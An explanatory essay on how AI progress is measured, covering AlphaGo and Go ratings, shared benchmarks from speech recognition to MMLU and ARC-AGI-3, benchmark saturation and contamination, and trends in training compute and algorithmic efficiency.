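Faster computers improved Go programs little between about 2000 and 2006. Go has so many possible moves that looking further ahead, as chess programs did, was rarely practical. In 2006 programmers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates a move by playing out many games from it, partly at random, and concentrates on the moves that turn out well. Programs could now use extra processors to play more games, and doubling the computing power added around 100 Elo points, with smaller gains at higher levels. In late 2014 programmers also began to use neural networks.

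### Was AlphaGo a sudden jump?

DeepMind's AlphaGo, which combined neural networks with tree search, beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes this as a surprise to researchers as well as the public, after years in which programs had been stuck around strong amateur level. However, *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (Brundage, 2016), written before the match with Lee, cites a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita, who extended the trend and expected superhuman Go within four years.

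AlphaGo was only modestly ahead of the trend in Go grades. In January 2016 an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan on a popular Go server, and a Facebook program had a solid 5 dan ranking. If a top professional equals an amateur 9 dan, as computer-go.info assumes, Lee Sedol was two to four stones stronger than these programs. At a stone a year, programs would have taken two to four years to reach Lee's level and somewhat longer to reach AlphaGo's.

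Elo ratings make the jump look much larger. The weakest version of AlphaGo that DeepMind reported was rated about 2,200, not far above Zen and Crazy Stone, while the version that beat Lee was rated 3,739. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs had gained an average of 84 points a year, so the difference represents about 18 years of progress, a moderate discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. But this calculation mixes two scales. Thompson and colleagues converted human grades into Elo, while DeepMind's ratings relied heavily on games between programs, which can stretch differences, as they did for Stockfish. Grades may instead compress differences, because they seem to lie closer together near the top. AlphaGo was probably several years ahead of the trend in strength, but these data are not enough to determine whether it was ten years ahead.

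Much of the jump came from hardware. The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors and 280 graphics processors, which run neural networks quickly, while Brundage could find no rival that used more than about 36 ordinary processors. With a single graphics processor, AlphaGo was only slightly better than earlier programs. Brundage concluded that there was probably some gain on equal hardware, but a much smaller one. Methods had clearly improved too, since AlphaGo's neural networks could beat all earlier programs even without tree search.

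Later progress looks more like an acceleration than a single jump. By October 2017 AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, had reached a rating of about 4,500 after three days of training. That was some 760 points above the version that beat Lee, with the same thinking time, a gain of about 480 points a year. Even if games between programs inflated that figure severalfold, progress was faster than before. Programs also became more efficient. A commenter on Christiano's post reports that KataGo, a later program, plays at 5 dan on one processor core without searching ahead, although training such a network takes far more computing power than running it.

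Go programs had been climbing through the amateur grades for decades before 2016. The clearest jump that year was in public attention, after news that a program had beaten a champion.

### From beginner to champion

AI Impacts also estimated how long programs took to get from the level of a human beginner to that of the best human:

| Game | Beginner level | Champion level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
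| Checkers | about 1956 | 1994 | about 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Go | before 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |

The dates are rough. For checkers, AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) starts with a program that Arthur Samuel of IBM demonstrated on television. It ends with a match in which Chinook drew six games against the champion, Marion Tinsley, who then withdrew because of cancer. For Go, Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, could establish only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The first Go program dates from 1968. The chess figure is based on ratings. If Deep Blue's match victory marks the end instead, chess took 40 years, about as long as checkers.

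Programs also improved past the level of human champions. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer's team proved that checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, and produced a program that nobody can beat (Geller, 2007, *Checkmate for checkers*). No comparable proof is known to be within reach for chess or Go.

Decades of gradual improvement can still produce an abrupt change in who wins, because the odds change quickly once two players are close in strength. Suppose a program gains 50 points a year while the champion's rating stays the same, and they play five-game matches without draws:

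| Years before or after parity | Program's lead | Expected score per game | Chance of winning the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 before | −400 | 9% | 1% |
| 4 before | −200 | 24% | 9% |
| 2 before | −100 | 36% | 25% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 after | 100 | 64% | 75% |
| 4 after | 200 | 76% | 91% |
| 8 after | 400 | 91% | 99% |

The program goes from likely loser to likely winner in eight years, after decades in which it would have lost almost every match. Champions rarely play such matches, so the public may see one defeat followed by one victory, as it did with Deep Blue. A rich sponsor can shorten the change further by buying more computing power. Each tenfold increase adds 242 points, so about 45 times as much computing power would add the 400 points, or eight years of progress, at once.

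## Shared tests for speech, images, proteins and language

Chess programs can be judged by whether they win, but someone has to check a transcript of a phone call to judge its accuracy. To measure progress in speech, vision and language, rival laboratories needed a shared set of examples with agreed answers. Such tests were rare before the late 1980s, and many early researchers doubted that the scores would mean much.

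### From distrust to the common task method

In the 1950s, pattern recognition researchers tried to make machines identify things such as handwritten letters. *Irreducible worlds of inexhaustible meaning* (Mendon-Plasek, 2023) shows that until the 1980s they rarely defended a program by citing the percentage of labels it got right. Laboratories used different training data, test data and learning methods, so scores of 80% at one and 70% at another did not show which program was better. Some researchers also wanted programs whose answers changed with context, reading the same mark as the letter O in one place and as a zero in another.

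Researchers had good reason to distrust accuracy percentages that came from inventors' own tests. Around 1960, Highleyman and Kamentsky at Bell Labs asked 50 people to write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the resulting 1,800 characters on punched cards. They then tried other people's methods on these cards. One method that had recognised 78.4% of characters in its inventors' own test recognised only 19.6% of the Bell Labs characters (Orr and Kang, 2024, *AI as a Sport*).

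Highleyman offered copies of the data to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping, and warned that it was an incomplete and temporary standard. Bledsoe, one of the inventors of the failed method, then trained it on 40 of the writers and tested it on the other ten. This was probably the first documented split between training and test data. Without such a split, a program can score well by memorising the answers.

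Shared tests became normal because of funding. American funding for AI had collapsed in the 1970s after projects failed to deliver what researchers had promised. In 1986 Charles Wayne, a manager at the US defence research agency DARPA, restarted funding for speech recognition using what is now called the common task method. All the participating laboratories received the same training data and task definition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which had no competing system, held back a test set and scored every system by the same rule.

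One of the first datasets, TIMIT, contained about five hours of speech from 630 people, who read ten sentences each. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2021) report in *Fairness and machine learning* that researchers who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing their own systems every hour. Funders could also follow progress without relying on the researchers' own claims. NIST later ran yearly tests of machine translation, and its *Past projects* describes a score based on how many edits a translation needed to become fluent and accurate.

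Church and Hestness (2019), in *A survey of 25 years of evaluation*, recall that few language processing papers had an evaluation section in the early 1990s, but nearly all did ten years later. They think the change has been good for the field, but worry that publication now depends almost entirely on numbers.

Companies adopted the method too. In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million to anyone who could make its film recommendations 10% more accurate. It kept about three million ratings secret and used half of them for a running leaderboard. It used the other half only to choose the winner, which made it harder to win by tuning a program to the leaderboard. The contest showed how well matrix factorisation worked, a technique researchers had proposed for recommending films in 1998. The winning entry combined 104 algorithms, and Netflix never used it because the extra accuracy did not justify the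 engineering work.

### Speech

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate, which is the number of words a system got wrong, left out or added, divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate in NIST's tests on broadcast news fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a year.

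The best-known series uses Switchboard, a collection of phone conversations between strangers on assigned topics. Saon, Kuo and colleagues (2015), in *The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, give the figures up to 2015:

| Year | System | Word error rate | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | A strong statistical recogniser | 43% | Early Switchboard test |
| 2000 | Cambridge University | 19.3% | NIST 2000 |
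| 2004 | IBM | 15.2% | NIST 2004 |
| 2015 | IBM | 8.0% | NIST 2000 |
| 2016 | Microsoft | 5.8% | NIST 2000 |
| 2021 | Best published result | 4.3% | NIST 2000 |

Only the rows for the NIST 2000 test are strictly comparable. On that test, the error rate fell at a rate of one halving every 12 years between 2000 and 2015. Between IBM's result of May 2015 and Microsoft's of October 2016, the rate was one halving every three years, and it then slowed to one about every 11 years. The faster progress came after researchers showed in 2011 that deep neural networks gave large gains on this task. However, the three-year figure comes from two results by different companies, so its exact value means little.

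It is harder to say when machines caught up with people, because estimates of the human error rate differ. In 2015 Saon and colleagues put it at about 4% and expected machines to match it within a decade. Seventeen months later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016) announced in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* that Microsoft's system had matched people. But they had measured the error rate of professional transcribers at 5.9%, a much easier target. Even the 2021 result is slightly worse than the earlier estimate of about 4%.

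IBM researchers then had people transcribe the same calls again. In *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), they concluded that machines had not yet reached parity on Switchboard, and that parity was "a distant dream" for calls between friends and family. They also found that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data. By 2021, IBM's Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury considered the benchmark practically exhausted in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*.

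An error rate depends on both the system and the test. *Learning string edit distance* reports that the speech recognition technology of summer 1996 got more than 45% of words wrong on Switchboard, a set of telephone conversations, but less than 5% when people read aloud. Newer evaluations therefore use many kinds of recording. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares 86 systems on 12 datasets, including long recordings and several languages.

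### ImageNet and AlexNet

The ImageNet contest, held every year from 2010 to 2017, asked programs to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, 118 of them breeds of dog. A program could make five guesses per image, and an answer counted as wrong if none of the five was right. These were the winning error rates:

| Year | Error rate | Reduction from previous year |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | – |
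| 2011 | 25.8% | 9% |
| 2012 (AlexNet) | 16.4% | 36% |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 29% |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 43% |
| 2015 | 3.57% | 47% |

AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* reports that the better of two people who tried the task had an error rate of 5.1%. Programs passed that level in 2015.

AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* found that AlexNet, which many people remember as a sudden leap, was less than ten years ahead of the earlier trend on each of three scales. The error rate fell by 2.4 points between 2010 and 2011, and AlexNet lowered it by another 9.4 points a year later. At the earlier rate that drop would have taken about four years instead of one, so AlexNet was three years ahead of the trend. It was four years ahead on the logarithm of the error rate and six years ahead on the reciprocal. AI Impacts considers these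 last two scales more plausible, because reducing the error rate from 50% to 49% is surely easier than reducing it from 2% to 1%.

This is weak evidence against a leap, because the earlier trend consists of a single interval between two contests. On the plain error rate, a ten-year jump was also impossible, since it would have required an error rate below zero. On the reciprocal scale, an error rate of about 13.3% would have been enough, and AlexNet's was only three points higher.

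AlexNet cut the error rate by 36%, and the winners of the next three years cut it by an average of 40% a year. AlexNet therefore looks more like the start of a faster trend than a one-off jump, although the two contests before it are very little evidence of the earlier rate.

Faster progress on one set of images might only mean that researchers had learned its peculiarities. They test new models on the same popular test sets tens of thousands of times, and a 1973 textbook warned about "training on the testing data". Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by collecting new ImageNet test images with the original procedure and running many older and newer models on them. Barocas and colleagues report that every model did worse on the new images, by the equivalent of about five years of progress, but models that did better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too.

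So the progress was real, but the exact percentages depended on the particular test used. Even a careful copy of the test changed them by more than AlexNet had beaten the trend on two of AI Impacts' three scales.

An easy test may not rank models reliably. MNIST is a set of handwritten digits from 1998. In a list of results from early 1999, the best neural network had an error rate of 0.7% on it, and the best support vector machine, a rival method, had 0.8%. Barocas and colleagues cite such close results as one reason interest in neural networks dwindled in the 1990s. The networks' advantage became obvious only on harder tests such as ImageNet.

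### Proteins and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, and biologists spent decades trying to predict the shape from the chain. Since 1994 they have compared their methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organisers hand out the amino-acid sequences of proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out but not yet published. Entrants therefore cannot look up the answers, which makes the test set unusually secure.

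CASP's main score runs from 0 to 100 and is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their true positions. On the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to use as a template, the best team's median score stayed at around 40 or lower from 2006 to 2016. DeepMind's AlphaFold raised it to about 58 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 to 87 in 2020. Across all the 2020 proteins, AlphaFold 2's median was 92.4, and scientists regard a score of about 90 as comparable with a laboratory measurement.

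AlphaFold 2 is a better candidate for a discontinuity than AlexNet, because the record before it is longer. The size still depends on which earlier years define the trend. If the best score was about 40 in both 2006 and 2016, the formulas that AI Impacts uses give:

| Assumed trend | Years ahead in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Straight line from 2006 to 2018 | about 17 |
| Exponential fall in the distance from 100, 2006 to 2018 | about 37 |
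| Straight line from 2016 to 2018 | about 1 |

The first two would make AlphaFold 2 a moderate discontinuity. The third treats the first AlphaFold as the start of a new trend, which puts AlphaFold 2 almost on trend. Both versions came from the same company within two years, so it seems most natural to treat them as one event spread over two contests. That event was a large break from the flat decade before it. The proteins change from one contest to the next, so the scores are less comparable than they appear in the table, but a rise from 40 to 87 is far too large to result from that.

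The predictions' usefulness probably rose more sharply than their scores. A prediction that is 60% right may be of little help to a biologist who needs to know where a drug will bind, but one as accurate as a measurement can replace months of laboratory work. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and John Jumper shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, which *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) calls the first Nobel Prize for benchmark-driven research.

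### MMLU and the S-curve

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), published in 2020, tests language models with multiple-choice questions on dozens of subjects, from astronomy to international law. Each question has four options, so guessing gives 25%. Lee lists these scores:

| Model | Year of score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2020 | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
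| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% |

The best score rose by more than 42 points in the first three years and by less than four in the next two. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% unless it has seen the answer key. Companies have since stopped reporting the scores.

A score with a floor and a ceiling tends to follow an S-curve even when ability grows steadily. Suppose that all the questions on a test are equally hard, and that a model's chance of answering one follows the Elo formula, with the question as its opponent. A model that gains 200 points a year would then do as follows:

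| Year | Model's lead over the questions | Score | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −600 | 3% | – |
| 1 | −400 | 9% | 6 |
| 2 | −200 | 24% | 15 |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 26 |
| 4 | 200 | 76% | 26 |
| 5 | 400 | 91% | 15 |
| 6 | 600 | 97% | 6 |

The model improved by the same amount every year, but an observer in year 3 would report that progress was accelerating, and an observer in year 6 that it was slowing to a stop. Real tests mix easy and hard questions, which stretches the curve over more years but still leaves it flat at both ends.

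In principle, the same formula can be reversed to straighten the curve. MMLU's usable range runs from 25% to 93.5%. Converting each model's position in that range into points puts GPT-4 about 540 points ahead of GPT-3, a gain of about 190 a year. GPT-4.1 was about 140 points ahead of GPT-4, a gain of about 70 a year. Progress on this kind of question therefore seems to have slowed to just over a third of its earlier rate.

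But that conclusion depends on the exact ceiling. If a few more questions are faulty and the real ceiling is 2.5 percentage points lower, at 91%, the later gain becomes about 310 points, or 150 a year, compared with about 220 a year before. Most of the slowdown then disappears. Scores near the ceiling therefore provide almost no information about how fast models are improving.

### How benchmarks die

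Many benchmarks end in saturation, as MMLU did. In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), Simon Ott and colleagues analysed results from 3,765 vision and language benchmarks. A large share had moved quickly towards saturation, and many others were never widely used. Progress often came in unforeseen bursts. Those data mostly predate ChatGPT. Akhtar and colleagues found in their more recent sample that older benchmarks were more likely to be saturated and that keeping the test questions private did not protect against saturation. That makes sense if most saturation comes from better models, since secrecy only prevents cheating.

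A benchmark can also stop working because its questions leak into training data, a problem researchers call contamination. Language models learn from huge collections of internet text, and benchmark questions and answers often appear online. Orr and Kang mention a widely used training collection that contained test examples from GLUE, an earlier benchmark of language understanding. A model trained on it could recall some answers instead of working them out. Developers can search their data for exact copies, but paraphrases and translations are harder to find.

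Errors in a test's answer key matter more as models improve. An error in 6.5% of questions hardly matters when the best model gets 44% right, but when the best model gets 90% right, such errors may account for most of its apparent mistakes.

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model writes a fix for each, and automated tests check whether the fix works. According to Epoch AI's page on SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI declared in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

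Some of these faults raise scores and others lower them, so subtracting a fixed error won't correct the results. The faults also interact. If a test accepts only one of several correct fixes, a model that has memorized the original programmer's fix will pass, while a model that works out a different correct one may fail. Late gains on such a benchmark could partly reflect more memorization.

Some of the harder replacements have not lasted long. Humanity's Last Exam, which MMLU's lead author helped to write, came out in early 2025, when the best model scored 13.4%. By April 2026 the best score was 44.7%. Scores rose faster on ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into unfamiliar game-like environments whose rules it must discover by acting. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every environment and the leading models scored under 1%. That November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2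 Astra scored 100%.

That perfect score came from a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79%. The setup is the software around the model, which can affect things like what information the model gets and how much of a record of earlier moves it keeps. Changing the setup raised the score by about 30 points, so a series of scores that mixes setups could show a jump even when no model had changed.

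Even on the standard setup, ARC-AGI-3 scores rose from almost nothing to more than three quarters in eight months, while MMLU scores took about three years to rise from 44% to 86%. AI progress may not have sped up as much as this difference suggests, because the time a benchmark lasts also depends on how widely its questions vary in difficulty. If they all require much the same skill, scores will rise quickly once models acquire it, as in the threshold case. A test with a wide spread of difficulty lasts longer at the same rate of progress. To compare the two rates, researchers would have to place both tests on one scale, using models that have taken both.

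## Growth in computing power and in the efficiency of algorithms

Unlike benchmark scores, training compute can be tracked on a single scale across almost the whole history of AI, but it measures only what developers put in. To relate it to results, researchers also need to know how much compute a given result requires, and that amount has been falling.

### Estimating training compute

Companies usually keep the training compute of their best models secret, so outsiders have to estimate it. If they know a model's design, they multiply the operations per training example by the number of examples. A language model's examples are tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, training takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number in the network), two to make a prediction and four to work out how to improve the prediction. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and learned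 from about 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3 × 10^23, operations.

If the design is secret, outsiders can start from the hardware instead. They multiply the number of chips by the training time, each chip's top speed and the utilisation, which is the share of that top speed the chips actually reach. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites leaked data suggesting that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on around 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. With an assumed utilisation of one third, the estimate is:

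| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Chips | 25,000 |
| Training time | 95 days, or 8.2 million seconds |
| Top speed of one A100 | 3.12 × 10^14 operations a second |
| Utilisation | one third |
| Training compute | about 2.1 × 10^25 operations |

Running at 30% utilisation for 90 days would give 1.8 × 10^25, and 40% for 100 days would give 2.7 × 10^25. This uncertainty matters little for long-run trends, because if compute grows fivefold a year, a 50% error equals about three months of growth.

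### Training runs since 1952

Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022), in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, collected such estimates for 123 milestone systems, starting in 1952. They found three trends:

| Period | Models | Doubling time | Plausible range | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2010 | 19 | 21 months | 17 to 29 months | 1.5-fold |
| 2010–2022, ordinary models | 72 | 5.7 months | 4 to 9 months | 4.3-fold |
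| Late 2015–2022, very large models | 16 | 9.9 months | 8 to 17 months | 2.3-fold |

Before 2010, the compute used in training runs grew roughly in line with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This suggests that spending on each run rose little, since computers improved at about the same rate. After 2010, compute grew much faster than chips improved, so developers must have been using more chips, running them for longer, or both.

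The change around 2010 was an acceleration, not a discontinuity. Sevilla and colleagues saw no noticeable jump in the data, and their results barely changed when they started the new era in 2012 instead. Their fitted line for the old trend reaches about 2 × 10^14 operations in 2010, and the line for the new trend starts between 4 × 10^14 and 10^15, depending on the models included. That gap equals roughly two to four years of progress at the old rate, well short of the ten years that AI Impacts required for a moderate discontinuity. Individual models are scattered around both lines far more widely than the gap between them.

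The very large models, which began with AlphaGo in late 2015, look more like a jump. Sevilla and colleagues put their compute at 10 to 1,000 times the trend for other models. But compute was already doubling about every six months, so even a 1,000-fold gap equalled less than five years of growth. At the rate before 2010, it would have equalled almost 18 years. It is also unclear whether these models form a separate trend. The researchers picked them by intuition and justified the choice afterwards with a statistical rule. Among record-setting models alone, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

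In 2018 Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, then at OpenAI, had estimated a much shorter doubling time of 3.4 months, or 11.5-fold growth a year. They used only 15 systems and fitted one trend to all of them. Their trend line began among ordinary models and ended with AlphaGo Zero, one of the very large ones, so the gap in compute between the two groups made it steeper. Growth did not continue at that rate. GPT-3, the largest training run of 2020, used just 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, the largest of 2017. Doubling every 3.4 months would have produced a 450-fold increase over the two and a half years between them.

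Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of four to six, which means it doubles every 5.2 months. For 2010 to 2024, the Longterm Wiki reports Epoch's estimate as 4.4-fold a year, a doubling every 5.6 months. Both doubling times are close to the 5.7 months that Sevilla and colleagues found for ordinary models, so the rate has changed little since growth accelerated around 2010.

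Part of this growth comes from longer training runs and may soon end. Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, because a developer that started later could use better chips and methods and still finish first. On current trends, training runs will reach nine months around 2027. If they then stop getting longer and nothing else changes, growth in compute will fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year.

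### Smaller runs at the frontier

The most capable models are no longer necessarily those trained with the most compute. Earlier GPT models had each used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before, and at that pace GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations. But according to Transformer, Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used less compute than its predecessor for pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. A run of 10^27 operations would have occupied at least 200,000 of the roughly 500,000 chips that OpenAI had at the start of 2025, and the company also needed chips for customers and experiments. Researchers had also found more efficient ways to turn compute into performance.

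Anthropic gave the clearest evidence of this change in December 2026. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) reported that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published this finding with the company's pretraining loss curve and said that public estimates had typically been too high. Anthropic had corrected an outsider before. In March 2025, Willison (2025) posted a writer's note that the company had said Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

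Fivefold growth a year may still describe the largest training runs, but someone who used that trend to guess the compute behind a leading model could be badly wrong. If compute grew at that rate from GPT-4's 2.1 × 10^25 operations in March 2023, it would reach about 9 × 10^26 by July 2025. Epoch's estimate for xAI's Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of, is within a factor of two of that, at 5 × 10^26. By the middle of 2026 the same trend gives about 4 × 10^27, some 40 times the limit that most of that year's Claude models stayed under.

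Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capability to better algorithms. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a developer could perhaps stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10^26 operations in a single run, even with no limits on its research. Laws in California and New York use that number to decide which models need extra safety measures. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进* reports that Anthropic considers its own training unusually efficient, so the lower threshold might affect it more than most other companies.

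Anthropic needs a lot of compute even though its training runs are small. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. It needs chips to serve customers, run experiments and generate artificial training data. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Experiments that use a lot of compute can lead to algorithms that need less of it, so the contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate.

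### Doing the same with less

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and tracking how much computing power it takes to reach it. If a result that once took 1,000 operations now takes 250, efficiency has risen fourfold. One example is the comparison of chess engines in which the older version needed 32 times as much computing power to match the newer one.

Grace's 2013 study of six domains covered game playing, logic puzzles known as satisfiability problems, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation problems such as scheduling, and machine learning. Gains from better algorithms were typically 50% to 100% as large as gains from faster hardware. Some optimisation programs roughly doubled in speed every year on the same hardware, while the programs in recent satisfiability contests improved by only 5% to 15% a year. Progress was mostly smooth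 from year to year. Several examples were well known because of their rapid progress, so they probably overstate the typical rate.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) counted the operations needed to train newer image-recognition networks to AlexNet's accuracy on ImageNet. Between 2012 and 2019 the compute needed fell 44-fold, which is about 1.7-fold a year or a halving every 15 months. Moore's law would have made the same computation only about 11 times cheaper over those seven years.

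The 44-fold gain in efficiency may greatly understate the progress, because the count starts when AlexNet already existed. Hernandez and Brown point out that older methods might have needed an astronomical amount of compute to reach the same accuracy, if they could reach it at all. The invention that makes a result possible may therefore bring the largest gain in efficiency, but this kind of comparison cannot measure it. A similar problem affects any study of a new capability.

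Language models are harder to compare, because few researchers can afford to retrain large ones. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues instead analysed published results from hundreds of models. They assumed that a model's error in predicting text depends on its size and the amount of text it was trained on, and that better algorithms have the same effect as increasing either one by a factor that grows at a constant rate. They estimated that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so algorithms become about 2.8 times as efficient each year.

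The study's estimate of the halving time is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 14 months. Over the 11 years from 2012 to 2023, halving every 14 months gives a total gain of about 700-fold, every 8 months about 90,000-fold, and every 5 months about 90 million-fold. Later papers usually quote the study's total of 22,000-fold, which is well inside this range.

In December 2025, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by Ho and a partly different group of colleagues, put the gain higher, at about sixfold a year, or a halving every 4.6 months. It measured performance by scores on many benchmarks instead of error in predicting text. Benchmark scores are more relevant to what models can do, and they also reflect improvements from later stages of training, such as learning to reason. However, they rise too when developers train models specifically for the tests or when questions leak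 into the training data, so some of the higher estimate may not reflect real progress.

### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two trends. It is the amount of training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since some reference date. If developers use 4.4 times as much compute each year and algorithms become 3 times as efficient, effective compute grows 4.4 × 3 = 13.2-fold a year:

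| Years elapsed | Training compute | Algorithmic efficiency | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 4.4 | 3 | 13 |
| 2 | 19 | 9 | 174 |
| 3 | 85 | 27 | 2,300 |

After three years, developers would get the same result as if they had kept the original algorithms and used 2,300 times as much compute. Effective compute would double every 3.2 months, with 57% of the doublings coming from more computing power and 43% from more efficient algorithms.

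These figures depend heavily on the estimate of efficiency growth. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency sixfold, effective compute grows 30-fold a year, and algorithms contribute slightly more than half of the doublings. Multiplying the two trends also assumes that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute in a small training run as in a huge one, which recent experiments suggest is often false.

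### Whether one yearly rate makes sense

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain. They undid one improvement at a time in a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same error. Most changes improved efficiency by less than a factor of two. Because the gains overlapped, the changes they tested, including the move to the transformer itself, together made training 7.9 times as efficient, rather than the 21.7 times predicted by multiplying the separate gains.

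Researchers compared transformers of different sizes with LSTMs (long short-term memory networks), an older design that reads text one step at a time. To reach the same fairly high level of error, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer. At a lower level of error it needed 29 times as much, and the fitted trend implied a gap of about 77 times for the training runs of 2017. The transformer's advantage therefore grew with the size of the training run, which was not true of most later improvements to the transformer.

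A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training text also became more valuable at larger scales. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI, including Jared Kaplan, advised spending most additional compute on larger models. Two years later, DeepMind researchers trained a model called Chinchilla and found that developers should increase the amount of text as fast as the size of the model. The two approaches give similar results for small models but not for very large ones.

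At 1.3 × 10^22 operations, which Gundlach and colleagues take as a typical budget for 2023, they estimate these gains:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 72% |
| Chinchilla's division between model size and text | 3.7-fold | 16% |
| Improvements that do not depend on scale | 2.6-fold | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360-fold | 100% |

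Two changes account for 88% of the gain, measured in doublings. The total gain corresponds to 2.1-fold progress a year, compared with Ho's estimate of 2.8-fold. For a very small model trained with 10^16 operations, Gundlach and colleagues estimate a much smaller gain of perhaps 20-fold in a decade, less than the 32-fold they expect from Moore's law.

This makes a yearly rate of algorithmic progress ambiguous. Suppose that developers keep using the same mixture of experts, an improved transformer that activates only part of its network for each token, and change only the amount of compute, which they increase every year. Their efficiency appears to grow 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, because the LSTM falls further behind as compute increases, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer. Some apparent progress in algorithms may therefore come from growth in compute.

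These results depend on a long extrapolation. The largest transformers in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the budget of 1.3 × 10^22 operations was far beyond anything the team trained. A small error in the estimate of how quickly LSTMs improve with scale would greatly change the 352-fold figure. Researchers have also put much less effort into tuning large LSTMs than large transformers, so better settings might narrow the gap. The team did not test the effect of better training data, which could explain part of the remaining 6.5-fold difference from Ho's total.

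In some versions of their model, Ho and colleagues let better algorithms change how performance improves with scale, but this made almost no difference, so they left it out. Their evidence is weaker than an experiment because newer models in the historical data usually also had more compute, which makes it hard to separate the effect of better algorithms from the effect of the extra compute. Gundlach and colleagues trained old and new designs with similar amounts of compute, so they are probably right that the gain depends on scale, even if the exact numbers are doubtful.

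*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the consequences with two formulas. In the usual one, capability equals *A* × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms and *T* is training compute. Researchers work out *A* from whatever compute does not explain, much as economists calculate productivity. The alternative is an extreme case in which good algorithms need enough compute to be useful:

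Capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

If algorithm quality (*A*) and compute (*T*) are both 100, capability is 10,000. Raising *A* to 1,000 leaves capability at 10,000 until compute grows too. If *T* then rises to 1,000, capability reaches 1,000,000. Someone using the usual formula would credit the algorithms with a tenfold gain at that point, although it appeared only with the additional compute.

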